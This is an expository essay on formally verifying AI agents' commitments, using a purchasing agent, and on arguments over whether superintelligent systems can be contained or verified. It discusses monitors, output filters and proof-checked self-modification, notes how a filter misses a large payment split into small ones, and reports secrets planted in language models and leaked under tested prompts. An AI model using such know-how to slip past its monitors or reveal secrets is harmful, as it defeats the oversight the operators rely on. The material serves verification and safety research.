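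The agent starts in state 1. The approval rule, G ((pay ∧ large) → signed), is false only in state 4, so the model checker works backwards from there:

| Round | States from which the agent can reach state 4 |
|---|---|
| start | 4 |
| 1 | 4, 2 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 4, 2, 1, 3 |

The starting state is in the set, so the agent can break the rule. If the program records which next state caused it to add each state, it can also print a counterexample, the run 1 → 2 → 4, in which the agent sees a signature, the manager withdraws it, and the payment goes out anyway. No test on the commitments alone could have found this fault, because it arises between reading the signature and paying. If the company locks the signature as soon as the agent starts to pay, state 2 leads only to state 3 and nothing leads to state 4. The backward search then ends immediately, and the approval rule holds on every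 run.

The company may also want the agent to keep paying, G F pay. The model checker looks for states from which the agent could avoid paying forever. It starts with states 1 and 2, where no payment happens, and removes state 2 because its only next state is a payment. State 1 stays because it can follow itself. The counterexample is the run 1, 1, 1, …, in which no manager ever replies. A counterexample to "eventually" has to be infinite, but in a finite graph there is always one that ends in a repeating loop, so a program can print it. The company can't fix this by changing the agent, but it can check the weaker commitment that the agent keeps paying if managers keep signing, (G F signed) → (G F pay), which holds.

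### What model checking costs

Computation tree logic (CTL) attaches "on every path" (A) or "on some path" (E) to each temporal operator. For example, AG EF pay means that payment remains possible whatever has happened so far. This is true of the repaired agent, even though it may wait forever. Every part of a CTL formula is true or false at a state, so a program can label each state with the parts that are true there, starting with the shortest and building up to the whole formula. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph multiplied by the length of the formula.

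An LTL formula describes a whole path. The program must check whether any path violates the formula while keeping track of which requirements are still open, and there can be exponentially many combinations of these. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard bounds as polynomial time for CTL and polynomial space for LTL. The LTL problem is PSPACE-complete, but the usual algorithms take time exponential only in the length of the formula and linear in the size of the graph. Since most commitments are short, the size of the graph is usually the bigger problem.

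People specify a large graph with a shorter description instead of drawing it by hand. If the agent handles 30 invoices at once and each can be in any of the four states, the system has 4³⁰ states, about 10¹⁸, but its description is only 30 copies of a four-row table. Relative to the length of such a description, CTL model checking is PSPACE-complete too, so CTL loses its advantage over LTL. Lomuscio and Raimondi, in *The Complexity of Model Checking Concurrent Programs against CTLK Specifications*, extend the analysis to CTL with knowledge operators and apply it to two model checkers for multi-agent systems, MCMAS and Verics.

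Knowing that model checking takes polynomial time is therefore of little use to a company until it also knows how the input describes the system. Jamroga complains in *Easy Yet Hard* that manipulating the context can change the complexity result for the same problem, and that the results are often far from the complexity people meet in practice. In a thesis on agents with limited time, memory and bandwidth, Rakib (2011) tried two typical problems in which several agents reason together. Both the analysis and the experiments suggested that a standard model checker on its own was unlikely to handle instances of a reasonable size.

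The verifier can sometimes avoid searching the whole graph. If the 30 invoices don't affect each other, checking one is enough, but not if they share a budget. The verifier can also use a SAT solver to look for short counterexamples. As in Cook's proof, it uses separate atoms for each step, adds clauses for the permitted transitions, and requires the rule to fail at some step up to, say, the tenth. A model of these clauses is a counterexample. If there is none, the agent keeps the rule for ten steps but might break it later.

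### Could any agent keep the commitment?

Wooldridge and Dunne (2001), in *The Computational Complexity of Agent Verification*, asked how hard it is to check a given agent in a given environment. In their research, the environment is a program that takes everything that has happened so far, together with the agent's next action, and returns the states that may follow. The environment can therefore include a supplier who demands payment in advance after three late payments.

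Suppose runs have a limited length and the agent's choices take polynomial time to compute. If a program can also check in polynomial time whether a finished run keeps the commitments, verification is in coNP, because a single bad run is enough to show that the agent fails. If checking a run is PSPACE-complete, so is verification, since a program can go through the runs one at a time and reuse its memory.

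Before the company signs a contract, it might ask whether any agent could keep it. This is the agent design problem. The task is either to reach some goal state or to avoid all bad states, within a limited number of actions. Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003), in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*, report the earlier results for agents that remember everything and add their own for "reactive" agents, which see only the current state:

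| The environment's response depends on | Is the response predictable? | The agent uses | Cost of deciding whether a suitable agent exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole history | no | the whole history | PSPACE-complete |
| the whole history | yes | the whole history | NP-complete |
| the current state | either | the whole history | polynomial time |
| the whole history | no | the current state | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
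| the whole history | yes | the current state | NP-complete |

The complexity is the same for reaching a goal and for avoiding bad states. An unpredictable environment acts as an opponent in a game, which explains the PSPACE result. In a predictable environment, a list of actions is enough to certify that a suitable agent exists. When only the current state matters, a program can work backwards through the states, much as in the four-state example. A reactive agent is a table with one action per state, and deciding whether some table works for all runs has the form of a Σ₂ᵖ problem.

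Reactive agents have short programs, while an agent that uses the whole history may need an exponentially long one. But some tasks require an agent with memory. Laurence and colleagues show that letting the agent see a fixed number of recent states and actions doesn't change the complexity class.

Stewart's *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* proves that the problem of reaching a goal is PSPACE-complete even in an environment with only three states and two actions, because the environment's program can store a complicated game in the history. Stewart also found that the original definition of a bounded run didn't make sense and replaced it with an explicit limit on the number of actions, under which the earlier proofs essentially still hold. If the agent must avoid bad states over exponentially longer runs, the problem can require exponential memory.

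A company can often make its environment depend only on the current state by recording the relevant history, such as a count of late payments, in that state. The polynomial algorithm then applies, but the graph it runs on grows with every fact the state has to record.

Without a limit on the number of actions, the design problem is undecidable. For example, an environment might have two states, *running* and *halted*, and allow the agent only to wait. After n waits, the environment simulates n steps of some fixed machine and moves to *halted* if the machine has stopped. The agent can therefore reach *halted* if the machine halts, and otherwise can avoid it forever. A program that tries longer and longer limits can eventually confirm that a reachable goal is reachable. But prohibitions such as the approval rule require an agent to avoid bad states, and no program can confirm every case in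 which an agent could do so forever.

### Social commitments

The approval rule applies to the agent for as long as it runs, whereas a promise to a supplier starts at some point and ends at another. Munindar Singh's work on multi-agent systems treats such a promise, called a social commitment, as an object with a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a content. C(agent, acme, delivered, paid) means that the agent is committed to Acme to bring about *paid* if *delivered* becomes true. Events then change its status:

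| Event | Status of the commitment |
|---|---|
| the agent accepts Acme's offer | conditional |
| Acme delivers | detached (the agent now owes the payment outright) |
| the agent pays | discharged |
| Acme waives the payment | released |
| the agent withdraws its promise | cancelled |

The parties can also change. If Acme sells its claim to a bank, the bank becomes the creditor, and an agent that then pays Acme hasn't discharged the commitment. A verifier that used a single atom *paid* would miss this.

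One way to check social commitments is to store their status in the system's state and use ordinary temporal logic. The formula G (detached → F (discharged ∨ released)) then requires the agent to eventually fulfil each detached commitment unless the creditor releases it. Each commitment multiplies the number of states by up to six, since it can have six statuses, including "not yet made".

Other researchers have added an operator for commitment to the logic. Like K, it is defined by what is true in a set of accessible states, so a program can label states with it as it does with other CTL formulas. El-Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues proved in 2013 that model checking one such extension of CTL, with operators for commitments and their fulfilment, is PSPACE-complete for compactly described systems, the same class as for plain CTL. Since the operator doesn't raise the complexity class, the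 choice between the two approaches depends mainly on which is easier to write correctly. I would store the status, because an auditor can then see in the counterexample when the commitment was detached and who the creditor was.

### An unlimited supply of invoices

The systems so far have had finitely many states, but a real agent receives new invoices from new suppliers for as long as it runs. If it can store any number of open orders and invoices, it can simulate a two-counter machine, using the lengths of the two lists as counters. So no algorithm can decide, for every such agent, whether it will ever make an unsigned payment.

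The trouble comes from how much the agent stores at one time, not from how many invoices it sees over its lifetime. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi prove this in *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2015) for the situation calculus, a first-order language for worlds that change through actions. A designer states when each action is possible and when each changeable relation holds after an action. The description is bounded if, for some fixed number b, each relation holds of fewer than b combinations of objects in every situation the agent can reach.

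One example of a bounded system is a warehouse with k storage locations and a shipping dock. A robot moves items between locations, and each location holds at most one item. Infinitely many different items may pass through, but the warehouse never holds more than k + 1 at once. Checking temporal properties of bounded systems is decidable and EXPTIME-complete.

The proof treats states as equivalent if they differ only in the names of their objects. Suppose the purchasing agent has at most three open invoices. A state in which invoice 7 has a signature and invoice 8 doesn't leads to the same kinds of future as one in which invoice 901 has a signature and invoice 902 doesn't, if no rule mentions these invoices by name. A bounded number of objects can form only finitely many patterns, so a program can replace the infinite set of states with a finite graph that satisfies the same formulas.

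Those formulas come from a first-order version of the μ-calculus, a logic that can express everything in LTL and CTL. This version can follow an object from one state to the next only while the object stays in the records. A verifier can therefore check whether every item now in the warehouse could eventually leave, but not whether an item that has left could come back, because the finite graph no longer distinguishes that item from a new one.

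De Giacomo and colleagues give three ways for a designer to obtain a bound:

- *Block actions that would exceed it.* The agent refuses a fourth open invoice until it has closed one. The designer must make sure that some action can always free a place, or the agent may get stuck.
- *Use only actions that remove at least as much as they add.* A menu with a fixed number of places works this way, since each new entry replaces an old one. No algorithm can recognise every description with this property, but it is often obvious.
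- *Let facts fade.* A fact disappears after a fixed number of actions unless something refreshes it, and there is a limit on how many facts one action can add.

Each of these may conflict with a commitment. An agent that has promised to process every invoice breaks that promise if it refuses some. Fading is harmless for signatures, because the agent will ask the manager again, but a forgotten fraud report could lead to a payment. An agent can't keep the rule "never pay the same invoice twice" by storing the number of every invoice it has paid, because that list grows without limit. It would need another safeguard, such as rejecting all invoices more than a year old and capping how many it accepts per year.

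If the initial records are within the bound, a program can check whether they stay within it in every situation the agent can reach, so the designer doesn't have to prove the bound by hand.

Montali, Calvanese and De Giacomo applied the same idea to social commitments in *Verification of Data-Aware Commitment-Based Multiagent Systems* (2014). In their systems, the conditions of commitments are first-order formulas over the data that agents hold, so "pay for each item delivered" can create a separate commitment for each item. The data may be incomplete and may come from an infinite domain. They proved that verification of rich temporal properties is decidable if each agent stores a bounded number of data items at any time. If records of open commitments count as data, the company must also limit how many the agent can have at once.

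### Suppliers with their own goals

Ordinary model checking considers everything the suppliers could do, including things that would ruin them. An agent may fail such a check only because of a supplier who delivers nothing and never gets paid. One alternative is to ask whether the agent has a strategy that works whatever the others do. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express this, and Bulling, Dix and Jamroga, in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, survey the complexity of its variants, which differ in what agents can see and remember. (An erratum withdraws two of the chapter's theorems, so it is worth looking for corrections before relying on a complexity result.)

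Rational verification instead assumes that the agents play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Suppose the purchasing agent wants deliveries to keep coming (G F delivered) and the supplier wants payments to keep coming (G F paid). Each day, the purchasing agent decides whether to pay and, at the same time, the supplier decides whether to deliver. If they pay and deliver every day, both reach their goals, so this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium if the purchasing agent never pays and the supplier never delivers, whatever the other does, because neither can reach its goal by changing only its own strategy.

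A verifier can ask whether the agent keeps its commitment in some equilibrium or in all of them. Here the agent keeps paying in one equilibrium but not in the other. Gutierrez and colleagues study whether some equilibrium satisfies a given formula. To find out whether all equilibria satisfy it, the verifier checks whether any satisfies its negation.

When goals and properties are written in LTL, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, even for an explicit graph. To test whether a run can come from an equilibrium, a program checks each agent that misses its goal on that run. The other agents must be able to stop this agent from reaching its goal whenever it departs from the run. Deciding whether they can means solving a game with an LTL goal, which is already 2EXPTIME-complete for two players.

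Simpler goals make these games much easier. GR(1) formulas have the form (G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F pₘ) → (G F q₁ ∧ … ∧ G F qₙ), where the p's and q's contain no temporal operators. The commitment (G F signed) → (G F pay) is one of them. Gutierrez and colleagues also consider agents that maximise their average payoff in the long run:

| Agents' goals | Property to check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
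| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |
| average payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

The approval rule isn't in GR(1) form, because it must hold at every moment and not just again and again. The designer can express it in that form by adding to the states an atom *violated* that becomes true when the agent breaks the rule and stays true forever. "Again and again, *violated* is false" then means that the agent never breaks the rule. The extra atom at most doubles the number of states.

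All these complexity results assume that every agent sees everything. Gutierrez and colleagues report that the problem is undecidable when agents have imperfect information, which is normal between companies that keep their budgets and stock levels private. Equilibrium is also a strong assumption to make about a trading partner. A supplier's software may have a bug, and a proof that the agent keeps its commitments against rational suppliers wouldn't cover that case. For a rule as important as the approval rule, I would rather check every possible behaviour and accept some false alarms.

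### Building the graph from a language model's answers

If a language model chooses an agent's actions, the agent's designer can't write down a table of its states and transitions. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) gets the table by prompting the model for an action in each state.

Their tool starts from a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. It prompts the language model with a description of the starting state and reads an action from the answer. It then adds only the states that this action could lead to, and repeats the procedure for each new state. The result is a Markov chain, a graph with a probability on every transition. The model checker Storm then calculates the exact probability that the agent ever reaches a bad state.

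Gross and colleagues tried five small open language models, with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three simple tasks. In Taxi, a car must reach a petrol station before it runs out of fuel. In Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice without falling into a hole, but it moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time. In Stock Market, it must trade shares without going bankrupt. For comparison, they trained an agent for each task by reinforcement learning, which improves a program by trial and error.

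| Task | Probability of the bad outcome with a language model | With the trained agent | Time with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 0 for two, 1 for three | 0 | 5 to 34 seconds |
| Frozen Lake | 0 for one, 0.96 to 0.98 for four | 0.18 | 0.5 to 15,276 seconds |
| Stock Market | 0 for three, 0.15 for one | 0 | 8 to 678 seconds, and one time-out after five hours |

The runs spent almost all their time waiting for the language models' answers. The slowest took over four hours for 17 states, about 15 minutes per state. It used the smallest of the five language models, DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, which generates long reasoning before it answers. The same language model caused the time-out in Stock Market.

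A probability of zero can mislead. In Frozen Lake, the language model that never fell into the water reached only four states. The shortest route to the goal passes through seven squares, so the model never reached the goal either. It kept the safety rule in the same way as a purchasing agent that never pays anybody. In Taxi, one of the two perfect scores came from a run in which the tool failed to find a valid action in two of the language model's answers. The tool can then fall back on a default action, so the result applies to the whole combination of prompt, language model and parser. Changing the wording of the prompt would require a new check.

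The method also requires the language model to give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, which Gross and colleagues ensured by fixing the random seeds. The check does not cover the agent if the company then runs it with other seeds.

The number of states would soon become a problem for purchasing. With amounts in whole euros up to €50,000, 200 suppliers, and a signature either present or absent, there are 20 million possible invoices. At one second per answer, asking about all of them would take about 230 days. Grouping the amounts into "over the limit" and "under the limit" would reduce this to 800 questions, but only if the agent's prompt contains the group instead of the exact amount. Otherwise the language model might treat €10,001 and €40,000 differently.

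Gross and colleagues' agents are memoryless, so each prompt describes only the current state. Most agents built on language models also read a record of what they have done so far, so each distinct record counts as a separate state. If four things can happen at each step, there are about a trillion possible records of 20 steps. At one second per answer, the tool would need some 35,000 years.

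## Do the undecidability theorems rule out verifying an AI system?

Prompting a language model for every possible record of 20 steps would take thousands of years, but it would eventually finish. Several authors argue that no algorithm could do the checking for advanced AI systems, even with unlimited time. Their arguments rest mainly on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

### Rice's theorem

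A program computes a partial function, which has no value for inputs on which the program runs forever. Let P be a set of some but not all of the partial functions that programs can compute. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes is in P.

Suppose, for example, that an algorithm could determine for every purchasing agent whether it ever pays a large unsigned invoice. For any machine M and input w, we can write an agent that responds to every invoice by running M on w and pays only if that run ends. This agent pays every invoice, including large unsigned ones, if M halts on w, and otherwise pays nothing. The algorithm could therefore be used to determine whether M halts on w, which no algorithm can do for every M and w.

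The general proof differs only in what the agent does after the run. An agent that never responds computes the function that is undefined on every input. If that function is in P, as it is here, the agent then computes some function outside P. Otherwise, it computes some function in P.

The theorem covers properties of the function a program computes, not properties of the program's text. An algorithm can easily check whether a program calls the bank from only one routine. If that routine always checks for a signature before calling the bank, and nothing can alter or bypass it, the agent follows the approval rule on every input. So a decidable condition on the text can guarantee a behaviour that is undecidable in general, although some safe programs will fail the condition.

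### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, consider a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They imagine a controller that reads a program R and its input D, and allows R to run on D exactly when this will not harm humans. Their argument has five steps:

- The controller must decide whether running R on D will harm humans.
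- For any Turing machine T and input I, a program called HaltHarm runs T on I in isolation and then performs a harmful action. It does harm exactly when T halts on I.
- So no algorithm decides, for every program and input, whether harm will follow.
- A superintelligent program can simulate any Turing machine, its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and its language contains a harmful action.
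- Therefore no algorithm can contain a superintelligence.

The problem is in the fourth step, which applies a result about all programs to a single program. Suppose the purchasing agent runs any script a supplier sends, but runs it in isolation and discards the output. The agent can simulate every Turing machine, and its language includes a command for paying, but the scripts can't affect its payments, so a verifier can ignore them. If the agent instead paid as soon as a supplier's script finished, no algorithm could decide for every script whether a payment would follow. The ability to simulate any machine is therefore not enough for undecidability, because the harmful action must also depend on the simulation's outcome.

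HaltHarm itself is easy to contain. A monitor can let it run and block the harmful action if it comes, without having to determine whether T halts. The monitor only has to recognise the action, which is simple for an unsigned payment but much harder for an email containing a program that somebody else will run.

The controller in the argument must also be exact, stopping every harmful run and no harmless one. The theorem doesn't rule out a controller that stops every run it can't prove harmless, though such a controller stops some harmless runs.

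Alfonseca and colleagues consider formal verification but reject it because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas people would want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering, and computability theory doesn't establish it. Programs written in Turing-complete languages, which can simulate any Turing machine, can be proved correct. Examples include the verified proof checkers of the SAT Competition.

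Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually halts, and leaves as many symbols on the tape as any halting machine with the same number of states. No algorithm recognises busy beavers in general. The paper reported that about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. With six states, however, whether one machine halts depends on an unsolved problem resembling the Collatz conjecture in number theory, so even very small programs can be too hard to analyse at present.

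### Adding Gödel and Trakhtenbrot

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes a broader argument about AGI, which the paper takes to be Turing-complete and able to rewrite itself. For a system that stays the same, the argument is:

- Safety is a non-trivial property of the function the system computes, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm decides it over unlimited inputs.
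- A formal theory adequate for describing the system must contain Peano arithmetic, so by Gödel's incompleteness theorem some true statements about safety have no proof in it.
- Restricting attention to finite hardware doesn't help, because by Trakhtenbrot's theorem no algorithm can confirm every sentence that holds in all finite structures.
- Even for one finite structure, checking can be PSPACE-hard.
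- Therefore no verifier for such systems is infallible, complete and tractable.

The conclusion rules out only the combination of these properties. A verifier that may answer "unknown" can be both infallible and fast. For example, the text check above approves an agent whose only payment routine looks for a signature, and answers "unknown" for everything else. A company that deploys only approved agents will reject some good ones but deploy no bad ones.

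In the step that uses Gödel's theorem, Gumbau Mezquita wrongly claims that first-order logic is too weak to contain Peano arithmetic, and that designers who need arithmetic must move to second-order logic, which can also quantify over sets and relations but has no sound and complete proof procedure. Peano arithmetic is a first-order theory, with induction as an infinite list of first-order axioms, one for each formula. It is still a first-order theory even though it has models with extra "numbers". Gödel's theorem applies directly to Peano arithmetic and to every consistent extension whose axioms a program can recognise, so the argument doesn't need second-order logic.

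Even the repaired step is too weak to support the argument. Some true sentences have no proof, but the approval rule for a particular agent need not be one of them. For the repaired four-state agent in the previous section, the rule can be proved in a few lines.

The argument from Trakhtenbrot's theorem has a similar gap. The theorem concerns all finite structures at once, and Gumbau Mezquita concedes that safety in any fixed finite structure is decidable. A company with one data centre needs only the fixed case. The theorem also doesn't prevent people from proving that a particular sentence holds in structures of every finite size. For example, the proofs of Paxos described earlier cover any number of computers.

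The PSPACE step is about worst cases. Gumbau Mezquita also overstates it by saying that if P differs from PSPACE, some specifications require exponential time. That assumption would rule out polynomial-time algorithms, but not algorithms with running times between polynomial and exponential.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

For self-modification, Gumbau Mezquita introduces an operator Φ, a computable rule that turns each program into its next version:

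- What the next version computes depends only on what the current version computes.
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. It turns a program that never answers, which counts as unsafe here, into another unsafe program.
- So "Φ leaves the safety status unchanged" is true of some computable functions and false of others, and Rice's theorem applies to it.
- Therefore no algorithm decides, for every program, whether its next version will have the same status.
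- Therefore only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a certificate that it will stay safe.

The last step doesn't follow. Suppose the purchasing agent refuses all unsigned payments and states its version number in every reply, and Φ only raises that number by one. The agent then computes a new function after every update. Yet by induction, every version keeps the approval rule, because raising the number doesn't change how the agent handles payments. Φ may break other programs without affecting the agent's own versions.

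A developer can also choose Φ. Suppose the agent installs a new version only if that version comes with a proof that it keeps the approval rule, and otherwise stays as it is. If the first version is safe and the proof checker is sound, all later versions are safe too. This Φ never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement, known as proof-carrying code, and objects that the agent will have to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too long. That is a real cost. A further objection, that the repeated checks have no general guarantee of correctness, is weaker. Finding a proof may be impossible, but checking one is mechanical, as with SAT certificates. (An agent that reasons about whether to trust its own proof system runs into Löb's theorem, a separate obstacle that the next section covers.)

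The same paper argues that AI supervisors can't close the gap, because a supervisor weaker than the system sees only a finite sample of its behaviour, and an equally powerful one needs a supervisor of its own. The point about samples is a good argument against relying on tests. If round t of testing covers invoices 1 to t, then however large t is, an agent can handle all of those properly and break the rule on invoice t + 1. But a verifier that reads the program isn't confined to a sample. The model checker in the previous section covered infinitely many runs by examining four states.

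### Building systems that can be checked

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that Rice's theorem applies to AI systems but stress that it concerns arbitrary ones. They propose starting from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems, each guaranteed to have the property because of how the developer built it.

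They also propose a filter that uses a program J to judge whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If J rejects the system's output, the filter replaces it with a default output that J accepts. For the approval rule, the default is to do nothing. The filtered system satisfies J by construction, however badly the inner system behaves, as long as the inner system halts.

The filter needs an acceptable output for every input, so it fails when commitments conflict, as the approval rule and the duty to pay every due invoice did earlier. It can also miss violations made up of several outputs that each look harmless, such as splitting a large invoice into five small ones, unless J has access to the record of earlier payments.

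Halting is therefore central to their proposal. A neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always halts, and if the input has L bits, a verifier can in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs. But in an earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out that running such a network in a loop, as agents do, can remove the guarantee that it halts. They recommend adding a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They note that this makes it decidable whether the system is aligned, but does not make it aligned.

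Contrary to what the paper suggests, knowing that an agent always halts is not enough to make its other properties decidable. For example, an agent could respond to invoice number n by running some fixed machine for n steps and paying without a signature if the machine has halted by then. This agent always halts, but it breaks the approval rule on some invoice exactly when the machine eventually halts, so no algorithm can decide for all agents of this kind whether they ever break the rule. The inputs must be bounded too. The counter bounds them if it limits the agent's whole lifetime, since the agent can then read only a limited amount of input.

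Gumbau Mezquita replies that although each finite system is checkable, one that rewrites itself may turn into any other finite system, so the guarantee must cover all of them, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies again. This is a fair objection to certifying one configuration by brute force and then letting the system expand, but not to the proposal to build from proven components, because a proof about the components and the ways of combining them covers every system that results. And if the hardware has a fixed size, the guarantee has to cover only finitely many configurations.

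The stronger objection to brute force is how long it takes. Melo and colleagues suggest that a limit of about 2⁸⁰ steps would be tractable. At a billion steps a second, one machine would need 38 million years to reach it.

### Someone has to write the property down

Rice's theorem assumes that the property P is already defined, and so does every method for getting around the theorem. HaltHarm contains a predefined harmful action, and Melo and colleagues say that defining J is the main practical difficulty with their filter.

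Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values in general cannot be written down as a fixed property, because people disagree, their values change, and AI systems may change them. But Großmann grants that narrow tasks can have explicit targets, such as restricting an agent to approved actions. The purchasing agent's commitments are targets of this kind.

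Even a narrow property, such as never revealing the company's bank password, can be hard to state. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) let the verifier use a program that recognises leaks, including translations and coded versions of the secret. A disguised version that the program fails to decode doesn't count as a leak, so an agent could be correctly certified and still reveal the password.

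### The cost of checking a trained network

Once the property is written down and the system is bounded, the remaining difficulty is the amount of computation. The oldest result here concerns ReLU networks, whose units output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As Großmann recounts, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. The typical question is whether some input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. If the verifier guesses which units output 0, it can solve the remaining linear inequalities in polynomial time, but with 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ possible guesses.

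Language models are transformers, which read sequences of varying length. At each position, an attention head scores the other positions and gathers information mostly from those with high scores. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, and Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, ask whether a given transformer accepts any input at all. If "accept" means approving an unsigned payment, this is the question whether the rule can be broken. The answers depend on how precise the numbers are and how long the input may be:

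| Network | Precision | Input length | Cost of deciding whether a violation exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network (Katz and colleagues) | exact fractions | fixed | NP-complete |
| transformer encoder (Sälzer and colleagues) | unlimited, or growing with the logarithm of the input length | unlimited | undecidable |
| the same encoder | unlimited | at most n | NP-complete, or NEXPTIME-complete if n is written in binary |
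| encoder whose position codes repeat (Sälzer and colleagues) | fixed number of bits | unlimited | in NEXPTIME |
| transformer with masked attention (Bergsträßer and colleagues) | exact fractions or a fixed number of bits | unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |

EXPSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with exponential memory.

The undecidability proof resembles those for first-order logic. For any tiling puzzle, Sälzer and colleagues build a transformer that accepts exactly the correct solutions, written out row by row. It computes each tile's row and column from its position, then attends to the neighbouring tiles to check that they match. The numbers it uses grow with the puzzle. If numbers have a fixed number of bits, a transformer can't tell distant positions apart, and one can cut pieces out of a very long input without changing the output. So if the transformer accepts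 any input, it accepts one of at most exponential length, which puts the problem of deciding whether it accepts any input in NEXPTIME.

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove a higher complexity for a different kind of attention, in which each position attends only to the nearest earlier match. If the input labels each tile with its column number in binary, the transformer can find the tile in the same column of the previous row. A small transformer can then check puzzles with exponentially many columns and any number of rows. For some transformers of size polynomial in n, the shortest accepted input has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10.

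No supplier will send such an invoice, so a violation that needs one is harmless. If the company limits the length of prompts, finding a violation is in NP again. After an update, the company might also want to check whether the new transformer accepts the same inputs as the old one. Without a limit on prompt length, this problem is also EXPSPACE-complete.

These results apply to a transformer that reads its input once and gives a verdict, but a language model that reasons in writing also reads its own output. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that transformers of this kind can carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to them if their output can grow without limit. Melo and colleagues note that, in practice, developers cut the output off after a fixed number of steps.

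Bergsträßer and colleagues write that verification tools have made substantial progress on networks without attention but still largely can't handle transformers. The existing methods for transformers are incomplete, so they sometimes fail to confirm a property that holds. Sälzer and colleagues point out that their theorems don't rule out such methods.

Feng and Stiller examine the bounded case, where prompts and answers have a maximum length. Certifying that no prompt produces a forbidden answer is then coNP-complete. Unless NP = coNP, some safe systems therefore have no short certificate in any proof system, and a developer who insists on short proofs must reject those systems. If the language model chooses its words at random, certifying that no prompt leaks a secret with a probability above 1% is even harder, because the verifier may have to count, for each prompt, the random choices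 that lead to a leak.

The complexity of certification also depends on the network's design. Feng and Stiller give a polynomial-time method for transformers in which every layer before the last attends only to a short stretch of text, and a single head in the last layer attends to the whole prompt. With two layers that attend to the whole prompt, certification is coNP-complete again, even if each has only one head.

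They also planted secrets in language models and ran every prompt from sets of 4,096, which exposed a leak in 30 cases. Testing a random 256 of the prompts would have missed every leak in 41% of those cases on average. Running the prompts in batches instead of one at a time changed the verdict for one of the 48 combinations of secret and fine-tuned language model. A company that certifies its agent one prompt at a time should therefore also run it one prompt at a time.

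## What happens when a commitment depends on proofs about another agent?

Suppose the purchasing agent must decide whether to pay and, at the same moment, a supplier's agent must decide whether to ship. Each gains 2 if both perform and 1 if neither does. If only one performs, it gains nothing and the other gains 3. Each agent therefore gains more by withholding payment or goods, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they call performing "cooperating" and withholding "defecting". If each agent maximises its own gain in a single round, both defect, although both would gain more if both cooperated.

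This can change if each agent can read the other's program before it acts. The company could commit its agent to pay only if the supplier's program is identical to the agent's own, character for character. Two such agents cooperate, and no supplier can cheat them, but one extra comment in either program makes both defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a less brittle commitment called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only true sentences about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

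The verifier now has to work out what follows from arithmetic and the text of two programs. This is undecidable in general, because the supplier's program could be written to ship only if a given Turing machine halts.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other before it will act. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and at first none of them gave the right answer with a valid argument.

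### Löb's theorem

Let □p be the arithmetical sentence meaning that Peano arithmetic has a proof of p. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if Peano arithmetic proves □p → p, then it proves p. It therefore proves □p → p only for sentences that it can prove anyway. This may be surprising, since □p → p means only that p is true if it has a proof.

Let A mean that the purchasing agent pays and B that the supplier's agent ships, and suppose both are FairBots. Peano arithmetic can then prove each of these lines:

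1. □B → A and □A → B, from the text of the two programs.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of each part.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

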